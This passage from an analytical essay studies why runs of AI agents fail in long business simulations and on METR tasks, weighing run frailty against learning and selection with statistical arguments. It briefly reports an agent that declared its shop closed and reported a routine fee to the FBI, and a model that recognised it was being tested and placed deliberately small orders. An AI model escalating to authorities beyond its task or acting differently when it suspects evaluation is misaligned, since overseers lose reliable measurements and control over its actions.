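Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, faced a similar difficulty with pilots, who often had no further accidents to study after a first severe one because it ended their flying. They therefore studied whether minor accidents could predict severe ones, assuming that a person's rates of the two were proportional. For agents, the equivalent of a minor accident would be a mistake from which the run recovers, such as a wrong price that the agent corrects the next day. Such mistakes may predict ruin well, but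 agents that often make them might not be especially prone to ruin.

### Where does run frailty come from?

Runs that share a model, a prompt and a starting state all have the same prospects before the first step, unlike factory workers, who arrive with different skills and habits. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) point out in *Divergent Paths* that identical starting conditions lead to both successes and failures on many tasks, so the outcome is decided during the run.

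One exception is a hidden feature of the simulated world. A simulator may use a random seed, a number that determines its random choices, to set how many customers will come or which suppliers are honest. Two runs can then start with the same visible information even though one world is harder than the other. This difference in difficulty is fixed frailty because it exists before the agent acts.

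Otherwise the differences have to develop during the run. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how the agent's loop can amplify the effects of the model's random choice of words. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) lists other sources of difference, including random results from tools, feedback from the environment, and small differences in how computers round numbers.

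Turning off the random choice of words does not make runs identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, some at temperature 0, a setting that should make the model always pick its most likely next word. In ten repetitions of the same 500 tasks, one agent at that setting solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of them. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, attributes such splits to decisions like which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation.

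Runs that take different paths may still have equal chances of failing. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a Llama model was right 71.7% of the time on tasks where its runs diverged early and 85.8% where they diverged late. But these were different tasks, and harder tasks may cause both early divergence and wrong answers. Agreement between runs at the second step predicted failure barely better than guessing.

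Gill and colleagues provide better evidence that runs come to differ in quality, because they compare runs of the same task. Using an agent's actions and what it observed, their methods separated successful runs from failed ones with a score of up to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score was calculated from completed runs, so the methods may partly be detecting the failure itself. But their model could also make confident predictions long before a run ended. Some runs therefore seem to go wrong well before they fail, even though they began under the same conditions.

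A wide spread in how long runs last is weaker evidence that the runs differ, because runs with the same constant hazard also fail at very different times by chance. *Stochasticity, heterogeneity, and variance in longevity in human populations* estimates that differences in frailty account for no more than 10% of the variance in human lifespans in its historical data. The share for agents may be higher or lower, but lifetimes alone are not enough to determine it.

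### Acquired frailty

Acquired frailty is frailty that a run develops because of its own early events. Suppose 1,000 identical runs each sign with a supplier on the first day. By chance, half choose a reliable supplier and have a hazard of 0.01 a day from then on, while the other half choose an unreliable one and have a hazard of 0.20 a day. From the second day on, the pooled hazard falls just as it would if the runs had been robust or fragile from the start.

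This case can be classed as either selection or learning. No run's hazard changes after the first day, so the pooled decline is entirely selection. But a run that chose the reliable supplier is safer than it was that morning, when it might still have chosen the other one, and an event within the run caused the change. If learning means any drop in hazard caused by an event within the run, this counts as learning, although the agent may know no more about suppliers than before.

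Suppose every run had a daily hazard of 0.105 before signing, and signing lowers it to 0.01 in half the runs and raises it to 0.20 in the other half. The average change is zero, so signing does not itself lower the pooled hazard. It does create variance between the runs. By the rule for the slope of the pooled hazard, that variance then makes the pooled hazard fall, because the runs with the higher hazard tend to fail first. If the agents had learned to avoid bad suppliers, more than half would have signed with the reliable one, and the average hazard would have fallen at once.

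Learning and selection are even harder to tell apart if the effects of good and bad luck accumulate over many steps, as they do in a shop's cash balance. Nerlove (2014), in *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, observes that differences between individuals may arise partly from path dependence. In Pólya's urn, all lasting differences come from path dependence if draws continue after failures.

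Acquired frailty may also fade. Heckman's estimates suggest that initial unmeasured differences between women tended to disappear with time, though work experience partly offset this by widening them. An agent that notices its supplier is unreliable and finds another becomes less frail, in this case through learning.

What counts as frailty depends on what an analyst treats as chance. If every random number in a run were fixed in advance, including those used to select the agent's words, the failure date would be fixed too, and the run would have no risk of failing before then. Defining a run's own hazard therefore requires saying which facts about the run we hold constant. For a business simulation, a sensible choice might be to hold constant the state of the world, the agent's notes and its current commitments, and leave future events to chance.

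### When the dangerous work comes first

In both explanations so far, the job stays equally hard. Suppose instead that the work gets easier, so that in every run the first step has a 10% chance of failing, the eleventh 5% and the forty-first 2%. The hazard after n successes is again 1/(10 + n), though no run has learned anything and all runs are equally fragile.

Front-loaded difficulty is quite plausible in a simulated shop, where the agent has to find suppliers before it can reorder from them. In a long coding task, the hardest part may come at the end, when the pieces have to work together, in which case the hazard would rise.

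When a job gets easier on a fixed schedule, the change is not learning, because it doesn't depend on the outcomes of earlier attempts. Heckman makes this distinction in his account of state dependence, which requires that earlier outcomes affect a person's chances in later trials. His example of a change that doesn't qualify is an urn in which someone randomly replaces some of the balls after every draw, whatever the draw was.

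With agents, a hazard that falls in response to success can look the same as one that falls on a fixed schedule. Every surviving run has succeeded at every step so far, so its number of successes equals its number of steps. Telling the two apart requires variation in the order of the work, or runs that reach the same stage with different experience.

### What breaks the equivalence

Measured differences between runs, which statisticians call covariates, can help distinguish learning from selection. Suppose half the simulated worlds have an unreliable supplier and the analyst knows which ones. If this is the only difference between runs and each run's hazard is constant, the decline should disappear once the analyst makes a separate life table for each kind of world. If agents are learning, the decline should remain within the separate tables. In practice a covariate usually captures only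 part of the frailty, so a decline that remains may come from differences nobody measured.

Covariates measured partway through a run need more care. The agent's cash balance or the quality of its notes may indicate acquired frailty, but the agent may also learn through its notes. Comparing only runs with equally good notes would then hide the learning the analyst wanted to find.

If runs continue after mistakes, the order of successes and failures can also help distinguish learning from selection. Pólya's urn is unusual because successes and failures reinforce themselves equally. Suppose instead that an urn starts with nine success balls and one failure ball, and that a success adds a success ball but a failure adds nothing. The probability of a failure followed by a success is then 1/10 × 9/10, or 9.0%, while the probability of a success followed by a failure is 9/10 × 1/11, or 8.2%. If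 each run had a fixed chance of success, the two orders would be equally likely, even if that chance differed between runs.

A record that ends at the first failure cannot show this difference, because the two urns are identical until then. Even when mistakes are recoverable, the difference is small. An analyst who looked only at the first two steps would need about 10,000 runs for the difference to reach twice its standard error, though longer records would reduce that number.

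Accident researchers tried several versions of this approach. In *Joint Distributions of Time Intervals for the Occurrence of Successive Accidents*, Bates (1955) discusses a test of whether a distribution is uniform or concentrated towards one end. The test suits accident times because, if a worker's risk is constant, a single accident is equally likely to fall at any point in the period. But Pólya's process also spreads accidents evenly, so the test would not detect its contagion. In *Methods of Discrimination Among Stochastic Models of the Negative Binomial Distribution*, Rockhold and Kilpatrick use waiting times and pairs of counts to distinguish proneness from contagion. In *Accident Proneness*, Kemp and Kemp (2005) judge that attempts to identify the right model in the hope of reducing accidents were largely ineffective.

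Interventions are more direct, because they change the supposed cause. One intervention is to take a run that has survived 40 steps and reset its urn to nine success balls and one failure ball. If the urn explains the record, the chance of failing at the next step rises from 2% back to 10%. If each run has a fixed chance of failing, or if the forty-first step is easier than the first, the average stays at 2%. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to erase what it has learned and leave the rest of the run unchanged.

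## How much do runs of the same agent differ in long simulations?

In *Vending-Bench*, the same agent could keep a small business profitable for months in one run and fail in another without selling anything. Backlund and Petersson published the simulation in February 2025, and many later business simulations for agents build on it. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. It orders goods from wholesalers by email, tells a second agent to stock the machine, and sets the prices. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates how many customers buy at each price.

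Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person who had never seen the task also played for five hours. Net worth in the table includes unsold goods at their wholesale price.

| Player | Mean final net worth | Worst final net worth | Mean days until sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 |
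| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

Sonnet had the best average by far, but it failed to increase its net worth in two of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run, and its other four failed within a few days.

The last column mixes failures with censored runs, which ended before any failure. The person's sales were still going when the session ended at 67 days. Sonnet's sales lasted for 82% of the simulated time on average, so some of its runs were probably still selling when they hit the message limit, which would make 102 days an underestimate of how long its sales could last.

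Most failures began on the morning of an order's expected delivery date, which the agent had received by email. The agent assumed that the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine, although the delivery might come later that day. The stocking failed, and the agent got sidetracked when it only needed to wait. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, the agent declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began typing its tool calls as ordinary text and continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed, realised hundreds of messages later that the goods had come, and then made some sales.

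The risk of this mistake begins with an agent's first delivery. It may later fall because agents learn to wait for the arrival notice, or only because the runs most prone to the mistake fail first, leaving the less prone ones.

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents break down when their memory fills up. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history. If reaching that limit caused the failures, the hazard should jump at that point in every run. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the memory filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.17. This is weak evidence against the memory explanation, because the correlation rises to 0.81 without one outlier, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped after 25 days and whose memory took 111 days to fill. But a high correlation would not prove that memory was to blame, since a model that does little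 each day will take longer both to fill its memory and to make serious mistakes. Better evidence against the memory explanation is that Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

### Vending-Bench 2

These models are now very old by the field's standards. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to its original Vending-Bench, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

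In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 had $11,182. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol in second place with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model knew that it was being tested and remembered details of the original paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it placed only small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices. A model starts every run with the same memory of what it learned in training, so that memory can change its average result but doesn't explain why its runs differ.

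The headline figures are averages over five or six runs, and Andon Labs also plots the average balance over the year. In the 2025 paper, each run of the two best models is plotted separately. The leaderboard's only measure of spread is a margin beside each score, which is $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and $2,094 for Claude Opus 5. If the margin is a standard deviation, a typical Astra run ended within about 7% of the average. If it is a standard error, the standard deviation is about $2,400, or 15% of the average.

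On either reading, probably none of the runs behind the September top ten went bankrupt. If one run in five had ended at zero, the standard error would be more than a fifth of the average, and no model in the top ten has a margin that large. Failure is still common enough to matter further down the ranking, where Grok 4.3 ended the year with an average of $35 after starting with $500. But the best agents now seem to survive the whole year, so all their runs are censored at day 365 and have no failure times to analyse.

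### Does a wide spread mean that some runs are frail?

Even runs that share one constant hazard can last for very different times. Suppose five runs each have a hazard of 0.01 a day, and so an average life of 100 days. Their combined hazard is 0.05 a day, so the first failure comes after 20 days on average. The four remaining runs have a combined hazard of 0.04 a day, so the next failure takes another 25 days on average. The last three gaps average 33, 50 and 100 days, so the longest run lasts 228 days on average, more than 11 times the average for the shortest.

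Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results look much like what a shared constant hazard would produce. Its sales lasted 102 days on average, so the shortest of five runs should last about 20 days, and it lasted about 18.

A better measure is the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of the failure times divided by the square of their mean. Under a shared constant hazard it equals 1, because the standard deviation of the failure times is the same as their mean. Now suppose that each run has its own constant hazard, and write L for the run's expected life, which is one divided by that hazard. Then

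squared coefficient of variation = 1 + 2 × (variance of L) / (mean of L)².

The second term is the effect of frailty. If half the runs have an expected life of 50 days and the other half 150 days, the mean of L is 100 and its variance is 2,500. This big difference in quality between runs raises the measure by only half, from 1 to 1.5.

A value above 1 can have causes other than frailty. Identical runs whose own hazard falls with a Weibull shape of 0.82 would also give 1.5, and the hazard could fall because the agent learns within a run. The value may also be below 1 even when some runs are much frailer than others, because failure times bunch together if every run becomes more dangerous with time.

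#### How many runs would it take?

Under a constant hazard, the standard error of the squared coefficient of variation is about 2/√n for n runs. With 100 runs it is 0.2, so an estimate of 1.5 would be two and a half standard errors above 1. A true value of 1.5 would still sometimes go undetected with 100 runs, because the estimate is noisier when runs differ.

Five runs are nearly useless for this purpose. With so few, the estimate tends to be too low. Under a constant hazard it averages 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.56, so an estimate of 1.5 would not be unusual.

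All the runs must also continue until they fail, since a censored run has no failure time to put into the formula. Cost is another obstacle. Andon Labs puts the API fees for one simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A hundred one-year runs would cost about $10,000 with Sol or $81,000 with Astra, and most would probably finish without failing.

The 2025 results include one case that looks like frailty. Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs kept selling for an average of 15 days, or 75 days in total, and four of them failed within a few days. If none of the four lasted more than five days, the fifth accounts for at least 55 of the 75 days, and the squared coefficient of variation is at least 2.2. Under a shared constant hazard, the chance that one of five runs accounts for so large a share of the total is 5 × (1 − 55/75)⁴, or about 2.5%. But with nine models, the chance that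 at least one would look this uneven is about 20%. The result is a reason to do more runs of that agent, but it is only weak evidence of frailty.

*RetailBench* (2026), in which agents manage a supermarket for up to 180 days, reports only the longest-surviving run of each language model, so readers can't see how much runs of the same model differ. Those runs lasted between 58 and 180 days. Reporting only the longest run overstates how long an agent typically survives. Under a constant hazard, the longest of five runs is expected to last 2.3 times as long as the average run. It also favors models that were run more times.

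### Why final balances differ more than failure times

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the best published data on repeated runs. It gave each of 18 models five runs of a simulated year on a Chinese online marketplace, with ¥100,000 at the start of each run. The agent bargains with suppliers, some of them fraudulent, and can manage up to four shops at once.

All 90 runs took place in the same simulated world. Fixed rules determine what customers buy and what prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. Fan and colleagues conclude that differences in outcome come from the agent's policy, not chance. This is reasonable for large differences between models, but five runs of one model share the same policy. Their differences must come almost entirely from chance in the model's output, and any frailty is acquired during the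 run, not fixed at the start.

Runs of the same model can differ widely in final assets. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, a model's best run typically ended with 2.76 times the assets of its worst. The ratio was only 1.55 for Kimi K2.6, but it was 57 for Qwen3.7-Max, whose final assets ranged from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790. All 70 runs of these models reached the end of the year, so an analyst who looked only at failure times would see no difference between them.

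One reason is that the cut-off limits how long a run can last but not how much it can earn. The other is that profits compound, because an agent can spend them on more stock. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its starting money by about 14, equivalent to steady growth of 0.73% a day. At that rate, an extra ¥10,000 earned on day 10 grows to about ¥133,000 by the end of the year, while the same sum earned on day 300 grows to only about ¥16,000. A run that grows 0.28 percentage points a day faster than another ends the year with 2.76 times as much money, which is the typical gap between a model's best and worst runs.

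Real businesses grow less smoothly than this, since demand limits what a shop can sell. But runs can still end up far apart in wealth without any of them being close to failure. This spread can also make the arithmetic mean a poor guide to a typical run. The *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard also offers the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a single very rich run.

The average is especially misleading when some runs fail. GPT-5.5 finished *E-Commerce Bench* with average assets of ¥702,000, but that figure doesn't represent a typical run. Two runs went bankrupt with debts of about ¥10,500 each, so the other three must have averaged about ¥1.18 million. Fan and colleagues note that once runs start dropping out, the average curve in their charts covers only the survivors, and for GPT-5.5 this selection effect makes the curve rise.

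A run that earns more is not always safer. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the two models that earned the most kept the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 that stayed solvent. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), 145 of 216 simulated firms lost money over 500 days, but only 16 went bankrupt. Studying the failure hazard therefore requires dates of failure, because a run with a low final balance may never have been in danger.

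### When do the failures happen?

When most runs survive, we cannot calculate the spread of failure times, but the dates of the few failures are still evidence of whether the hazard changes over time. A constant, low hazard should spread failures almost evenly over the simulation, while a falling hazard would put most of them near the start.

In *E-Commerce Bench*, ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt, both on day 17, and the other three lasted the year. If GPT-5.5's hazard were constant and high enough for two in five runs to fail within a year, two runs that failed within the year would have about a one in 300 chance of both failing by day 17. Even allowing for this being the most striking case, its hazard almost certainly fell.

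The reason is probably the timing of payments. Customers' money stays in escrow for nine days before the agent can withdraw it, and no run had any revenue available before day 15. A run ends after ten mornings in a row with an overdrawn account, so the two GPT-5.5 agents must have run out of cash by about day 8, before they could have been paid. In 49 of the 90 runs, the bank balance reached its lowest point in January. The first weeks are dangerous for every run, and the danger passes once money starts coming in, whether or not the agent has learned anything.

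Some runs take longer to fail from an early mistake. In January of one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four shops with more stock than it could sell. The run was already frail then, but it did not go bankrupt until May.

Fan and colleagues also looked for learning directly, by checking whether agents got better prices when they bought the same item from the same honest supplier again. Across 8,647 repeat purchases, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining prices down over the year. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, whose prices improved. For 17 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. An agent might still learn to stay solvent, for example by keeping more cash in reserve, even if it keeps overpaying. But these results make it hard to assume that an agent that has survived for a long time has learned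 much from the experience.

#### CEO Arena

*CEO Arena* suggests the opposite. Eight firms, each run by its own agent, compete for the same customers for 500 days. A firm goes bankrupt if it ends a day with negative cash. Yan and colleagues ran 27 markets with eight language models and one simple rule-based agent, so each of the nine agents ran 24 firms. Five of the nine never had a firm go bankrupt.

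Yan and colleagues also report how many weekly decisions each agent's firms made while still in business. A firm that survives makes 72 decisions, so one can calculate the average date of bankruptcy from the shortfall.

| Agent | Bankruptcies among 24 firms | Average day of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 9 | 321 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 389 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 | 340 |

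The 16 bankruptcies happen on about day 293 on average. A low constant hazard would give an average near day 250, with a standard error of about 36 days, so the failures come slightly late, but chance could explain the difference. For Doubao, the agent with the most failures, a constant hazard that matched its failure rate would give an average of about day 230, with a standard error of 48 days. Its average is nearly two standard errors later than that, which hints at a rising hazard. But firms in the same market affect each other, and the 27 markets use only three random seeds, so the true uncertainty is larger than these standard errors.

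The pooled record therefore shows no sign of a falling failure hazard. DeepSeek V4 Pro's three bankruptcies did come early, but that is too few to support a firm conclusion.

The results probably differ from those of *E-Commerce Bench* because firms in *CEO Arena* start with far more money than they need. Their initial $500,000 would cover basic overheads for 1,250 days, so a firm can fail only by spending heavily on other things, which it can do at any time. One Doubao firm still had $467,000 on day 106, when it spent almost all of it on stock, and it was bankrupt four days later. A DeepSeek V4 Pro firm raised its spending on development and marketing to $138,450 a day and went from $339,000 to bankruptcy in three days. Neither firm was short of cash beforehand, but the agents may already have shown signs of poor judgment that cash balances alone don't reveal.

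When firms compete, one firm's bankruptcy leaves more customers for its rivals. The surviving firms may then become less likely to fail, even if no agent has learned anything and all the agents were equally good from the start.

A simulation can also be more dangerous at particular dates. In EnterpriseArena, an agent manages the finances of a microlender for up to 132 months and faces three economic crises. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) reports the share of runs that reach months 32, 59, 112 and 132, which gives a short life table. The hazard in such a simulation will probably rise around each crisis and fall afterwards, and an analyst who saw only the calm period after a crisis could mistake that fall for learning.

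Long simulations provide good evidence that runs of the same agent can end very differently, and some evidence that the hazard can fall after a dangerous start. They do not show that the hazard generally falls, and none has enough failures from a single agent to measure run frailty. Where the hazard clearly falls, as it does for GPT-5.5, the rules of the simulation explain the timing better than learning does. More runs of one agent, continued until nearly all fail, would show how fast the pooled hazard falls. To find out why, researchers would also need to record each run's state before it failed.

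## Do success rates on tasks of different lengths show a declining hazard?

AI agents succeed less often on METR tasks that take humans longer, but their success rate on long tasks is higher than a constant hazard would predict. Hamilton (2026) and Ord took this as evidence that the hazard declines as an agent works through a task. The same success rates would appear if the hazard were constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others, so these rates can't establish a decline.

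### METR's success curves

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For each agent it fits the curve

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks with human time t. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At β = 1, doubling the human time halves the odds of success. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is the familiar S-shaped logistic curve. Statisticians call it log-logistic.

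*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles and points out that the logistic form is convenient but isn't a theory of how agents fail. On those puzzles, exponential decay curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

METR's measured horizons have grown quickly, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, that the human times for many of those were guesses, and that the best agents could complete nearly all of the suite. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

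METR's newest measurements appeared in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week. The debate about hazards, however, uses METR's two earlier suites, Time Horizon 1.0 with 170 tasks and Time Horizon 1.1 with 228.

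### From a half-life to a declining hazard

Ord's 2025 account describes each agent with a single number, because under a constant hazard the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks should complete a quarter of all two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives 19 minutes, while METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, which have an extra parameter. Constant hazards would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had both been doubling about every seven months, since halving the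 hazard doubles every horizon.

Ord asked for a formal test of whether the hazard is constant. He also noted in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to decline, which could make the test's result misleading.

Hamilton ran such a test in January 2026, fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. Here κ stands for the fitted shape and k for the shape of the hazard within a task. Every κ was below 1, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. Hamilton concluded that agents get better as a task goes on, and that people improve even more. In his reading, a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

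The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven language models and worse for seven, and a joint analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Hamilton warned that the data were limited and that human time and difficulty are "basically the same thing" in them, which makes it hard to say what a change with human time means.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and can't fit worse. He also noticed that the κ values clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved, with all the progress coming from a lower hazard at every point in the task. He did not return to his footnote about easy and hard tasks.

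The choice of curve matters most when work requires a high success rate. With a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of 51 seconds, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 implies 3 seconds. Ord estimated that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's and thought the data were insufficient to choose between those two curves.

### Constant hazards that differ between tasks

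Suppose that each task has its own constant hazard λ per minute of human time, so that an agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−λt). Suppose also that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Most tasks then have a fairly low hazard, and a few have one several times the average. The average success rate at length t is

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) × h exp(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h).

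This is exactly METR's curve with β = 1. It reaches 80% at t = h/4, or about 15 minutes when h = 59 minutes, which matches METR's measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord's 19 minutes was also within the margin of error, so the match doesn't prove that this mixture is right. But constant hazards can account for the measured figure without the hazard declining within a task.

The next table compares this mixture with a single constant hazard and with a Weibull curve, all with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

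| Human time | One constant hazard for all tasks | Constant hazards that differ between tasks | Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% | 9% |

On long tasks, the mixture is much closer to the Weibull curve than to the single constant hazard because the successes come mainly from easy tasks. Among four-hour tasks, 57% have a success probability below 10% and only 16% have one above 50%, but that 16% accounts for more than half of the successes.

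Reading the mixture's curve as a survival curve gives a hazard of 1/(h + t), which falls from 1.7% per minute at the start to half that after 59 minutes, even though no individual task has a falling hazard.

### What can a fitted curve rule out?

The exponential distribution is convenient, but the argument does not depend on it. Zhao proves that every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less is a mixture of constant hazards. There is a simple check for this. On a log-logistic curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is

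t80/t50 = 4^(−1/β),

so β is at most 1 exactly when the ratio is at most 1/4. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio is 15/59, or just over 1/4, which puts β very close to 1.

Zhao's second result covers hazards that change within a task. Suppose an agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z × (t/s)^k), where Z is the task's frailty and the distribution of Z is the same at every length. Then a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any within-task shape k ≥ β, but not from a smaller k. Similarly, a Weibull curve with fitted shape κ implies only that k ≥ κ.

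Hamilton's value of 0.6 is therefore a lower limit on k. Within each task, the hazard could fall (k = 0.6), stay constant (k = 1) or double whenever t doubles (k = 2). Data from more tasks would give a more precise estimate of κ but would not narrow these possibilities.

The limit exists because mixing can make the hazard appear to fall more steeply or rise less steeply, but never the reverse. In Zhao's model, if u = (t/s)^k, matching METR's curve requires the average of exp(−Zu) across tasks to equal 1/(1 + c × u^(β/k)) for some constant c. The failure rate on very short tasks is then about c × u^(β/k), which would shrink faster than u if β were larger than k. But the failure rate on short tasks cannot shrink faster than u unless the average frailty is zero, in which case no task would ever fail. If β is k or less, a suitable distribution of frailty always exists.

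Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for the leading models.

#### Does the argument need impossibly hard tasks?

A possible weakness of Zhao's result is that, to match METR's curve exactly with k above β, the frailty distribution must include tasks so hard that its mean is infinite. If the mean must be finite, Zhao's model allows only k = β, and the hazard must decline whenever β is below 1.

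The objection matters little in practice, because a frailty distribution with a finite mean can give nearly the same curve. Suppose every task has a constant hazard and frailty follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2. The resulting success curve has the same 50% and 80% points as a log-logistic curve with β = 0.83, and the two differ by less than 4 percentage points on all tasks up to four times the 50% horizon. Whether the mean is finite depends only on success rates for extremely short tasks, where almost every attempt succeeds.

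The following table gives the fitted shape for gamma frailty with different variances, using a Weibull curve drawn through the 80% and 50% points.

| Variance of task frailty | κ if every task has a constant hazard (k = 1) | κ if every task's hazard rises steadily (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

With a variance between 1 and 3, constant hazards can produce most of the range that Hamilton found for leading models. This spread is large, with a standard deviation of 1 to 1.7 times the mean, but it is not implausible for tasks that range from fixing a small bug to training a classifier. If hazards rise, the spread must be even wider to give a κ below 1.

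#### Fitted slopes above 1

A slope above 1 would be more informative, because constant hazards can't produce it. Within Zhao's model, it implies that the hazard rises. Zhao's estimate of β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models on Time Horizon 1.0, including 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5. But Zhao gives no margin of error for these slopes, and values so close to 1 are weak evidence that the hazard rises.

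This seems to contradict Hamilton, who found signs of decline for every model in METR's data. The two fits can disagree because a log-logistic hazard with β above 1 rises and then falls, whereas a Weibull hazard cannot change direction. If the fall influences the Weibull fit more than the rise does, κ can be below 1 even though the log-logistic hazard rises at first.

The slopes also depend on the task suite. On Time Horizon 1.1, only one of 20 models had a β above 1, and GPT-5's β fell from 1.11 to 0.79. Its 80% horizon was 29% of its 50% horizon on the earlier suite and 17% on the new one. METR (2026) changed both the tasks and the software for running them, and GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%. If the slope measured how GPT-5's hazard changes during a task, it should not have changed so much with the new test, unless the old estimate was mostly noise.

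### Why do the agents' fitted shapes agree?

All fourteen models had a κ below 1, which Ord found persuasive. But the models attempted the same or nearly the same tasks. If those tasks differ greatly in difficulty, that will lower κ for every model, so the fourteen low values are much weaker evidence than fourteen independent results would be.

Differences between tasks could also explain why κ hardly changed as models improved. If a better model has half the hazard of its predecessor on every task, its success curve moves towards longer tasks but keeps the same shape on a logarithmic scale, because the relative difficulty of the tasks has not changed. κ would also stay the same if hazard declined within tasks in the same way for all agents, so its stability does not favour either explanation.

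The differences in slope between agents may mean little. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared METR's method with a version that gives all agents the same slope. When they fitted both to part of the data and tested them on the rest, the single slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures. This may also help explain why Hamilton's estimate of κ for Claude Opus 4.5 was ordinary. Ord's post had expected it to be lower than other models' because Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. With so few tasks near any one agent's horizon, either number could be far off. METR (2026) puts the usual error in a horizon at about a factor of two in each direction.

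### How much do tasks of the same length differ?

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the spread directly with a method from educational testing, which infers the difficulty of each exam question and the ability of each student from the answers. Moss treated the agents as students and METR's tasks as questions. In this model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, plus a random amount specific to the task, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty.

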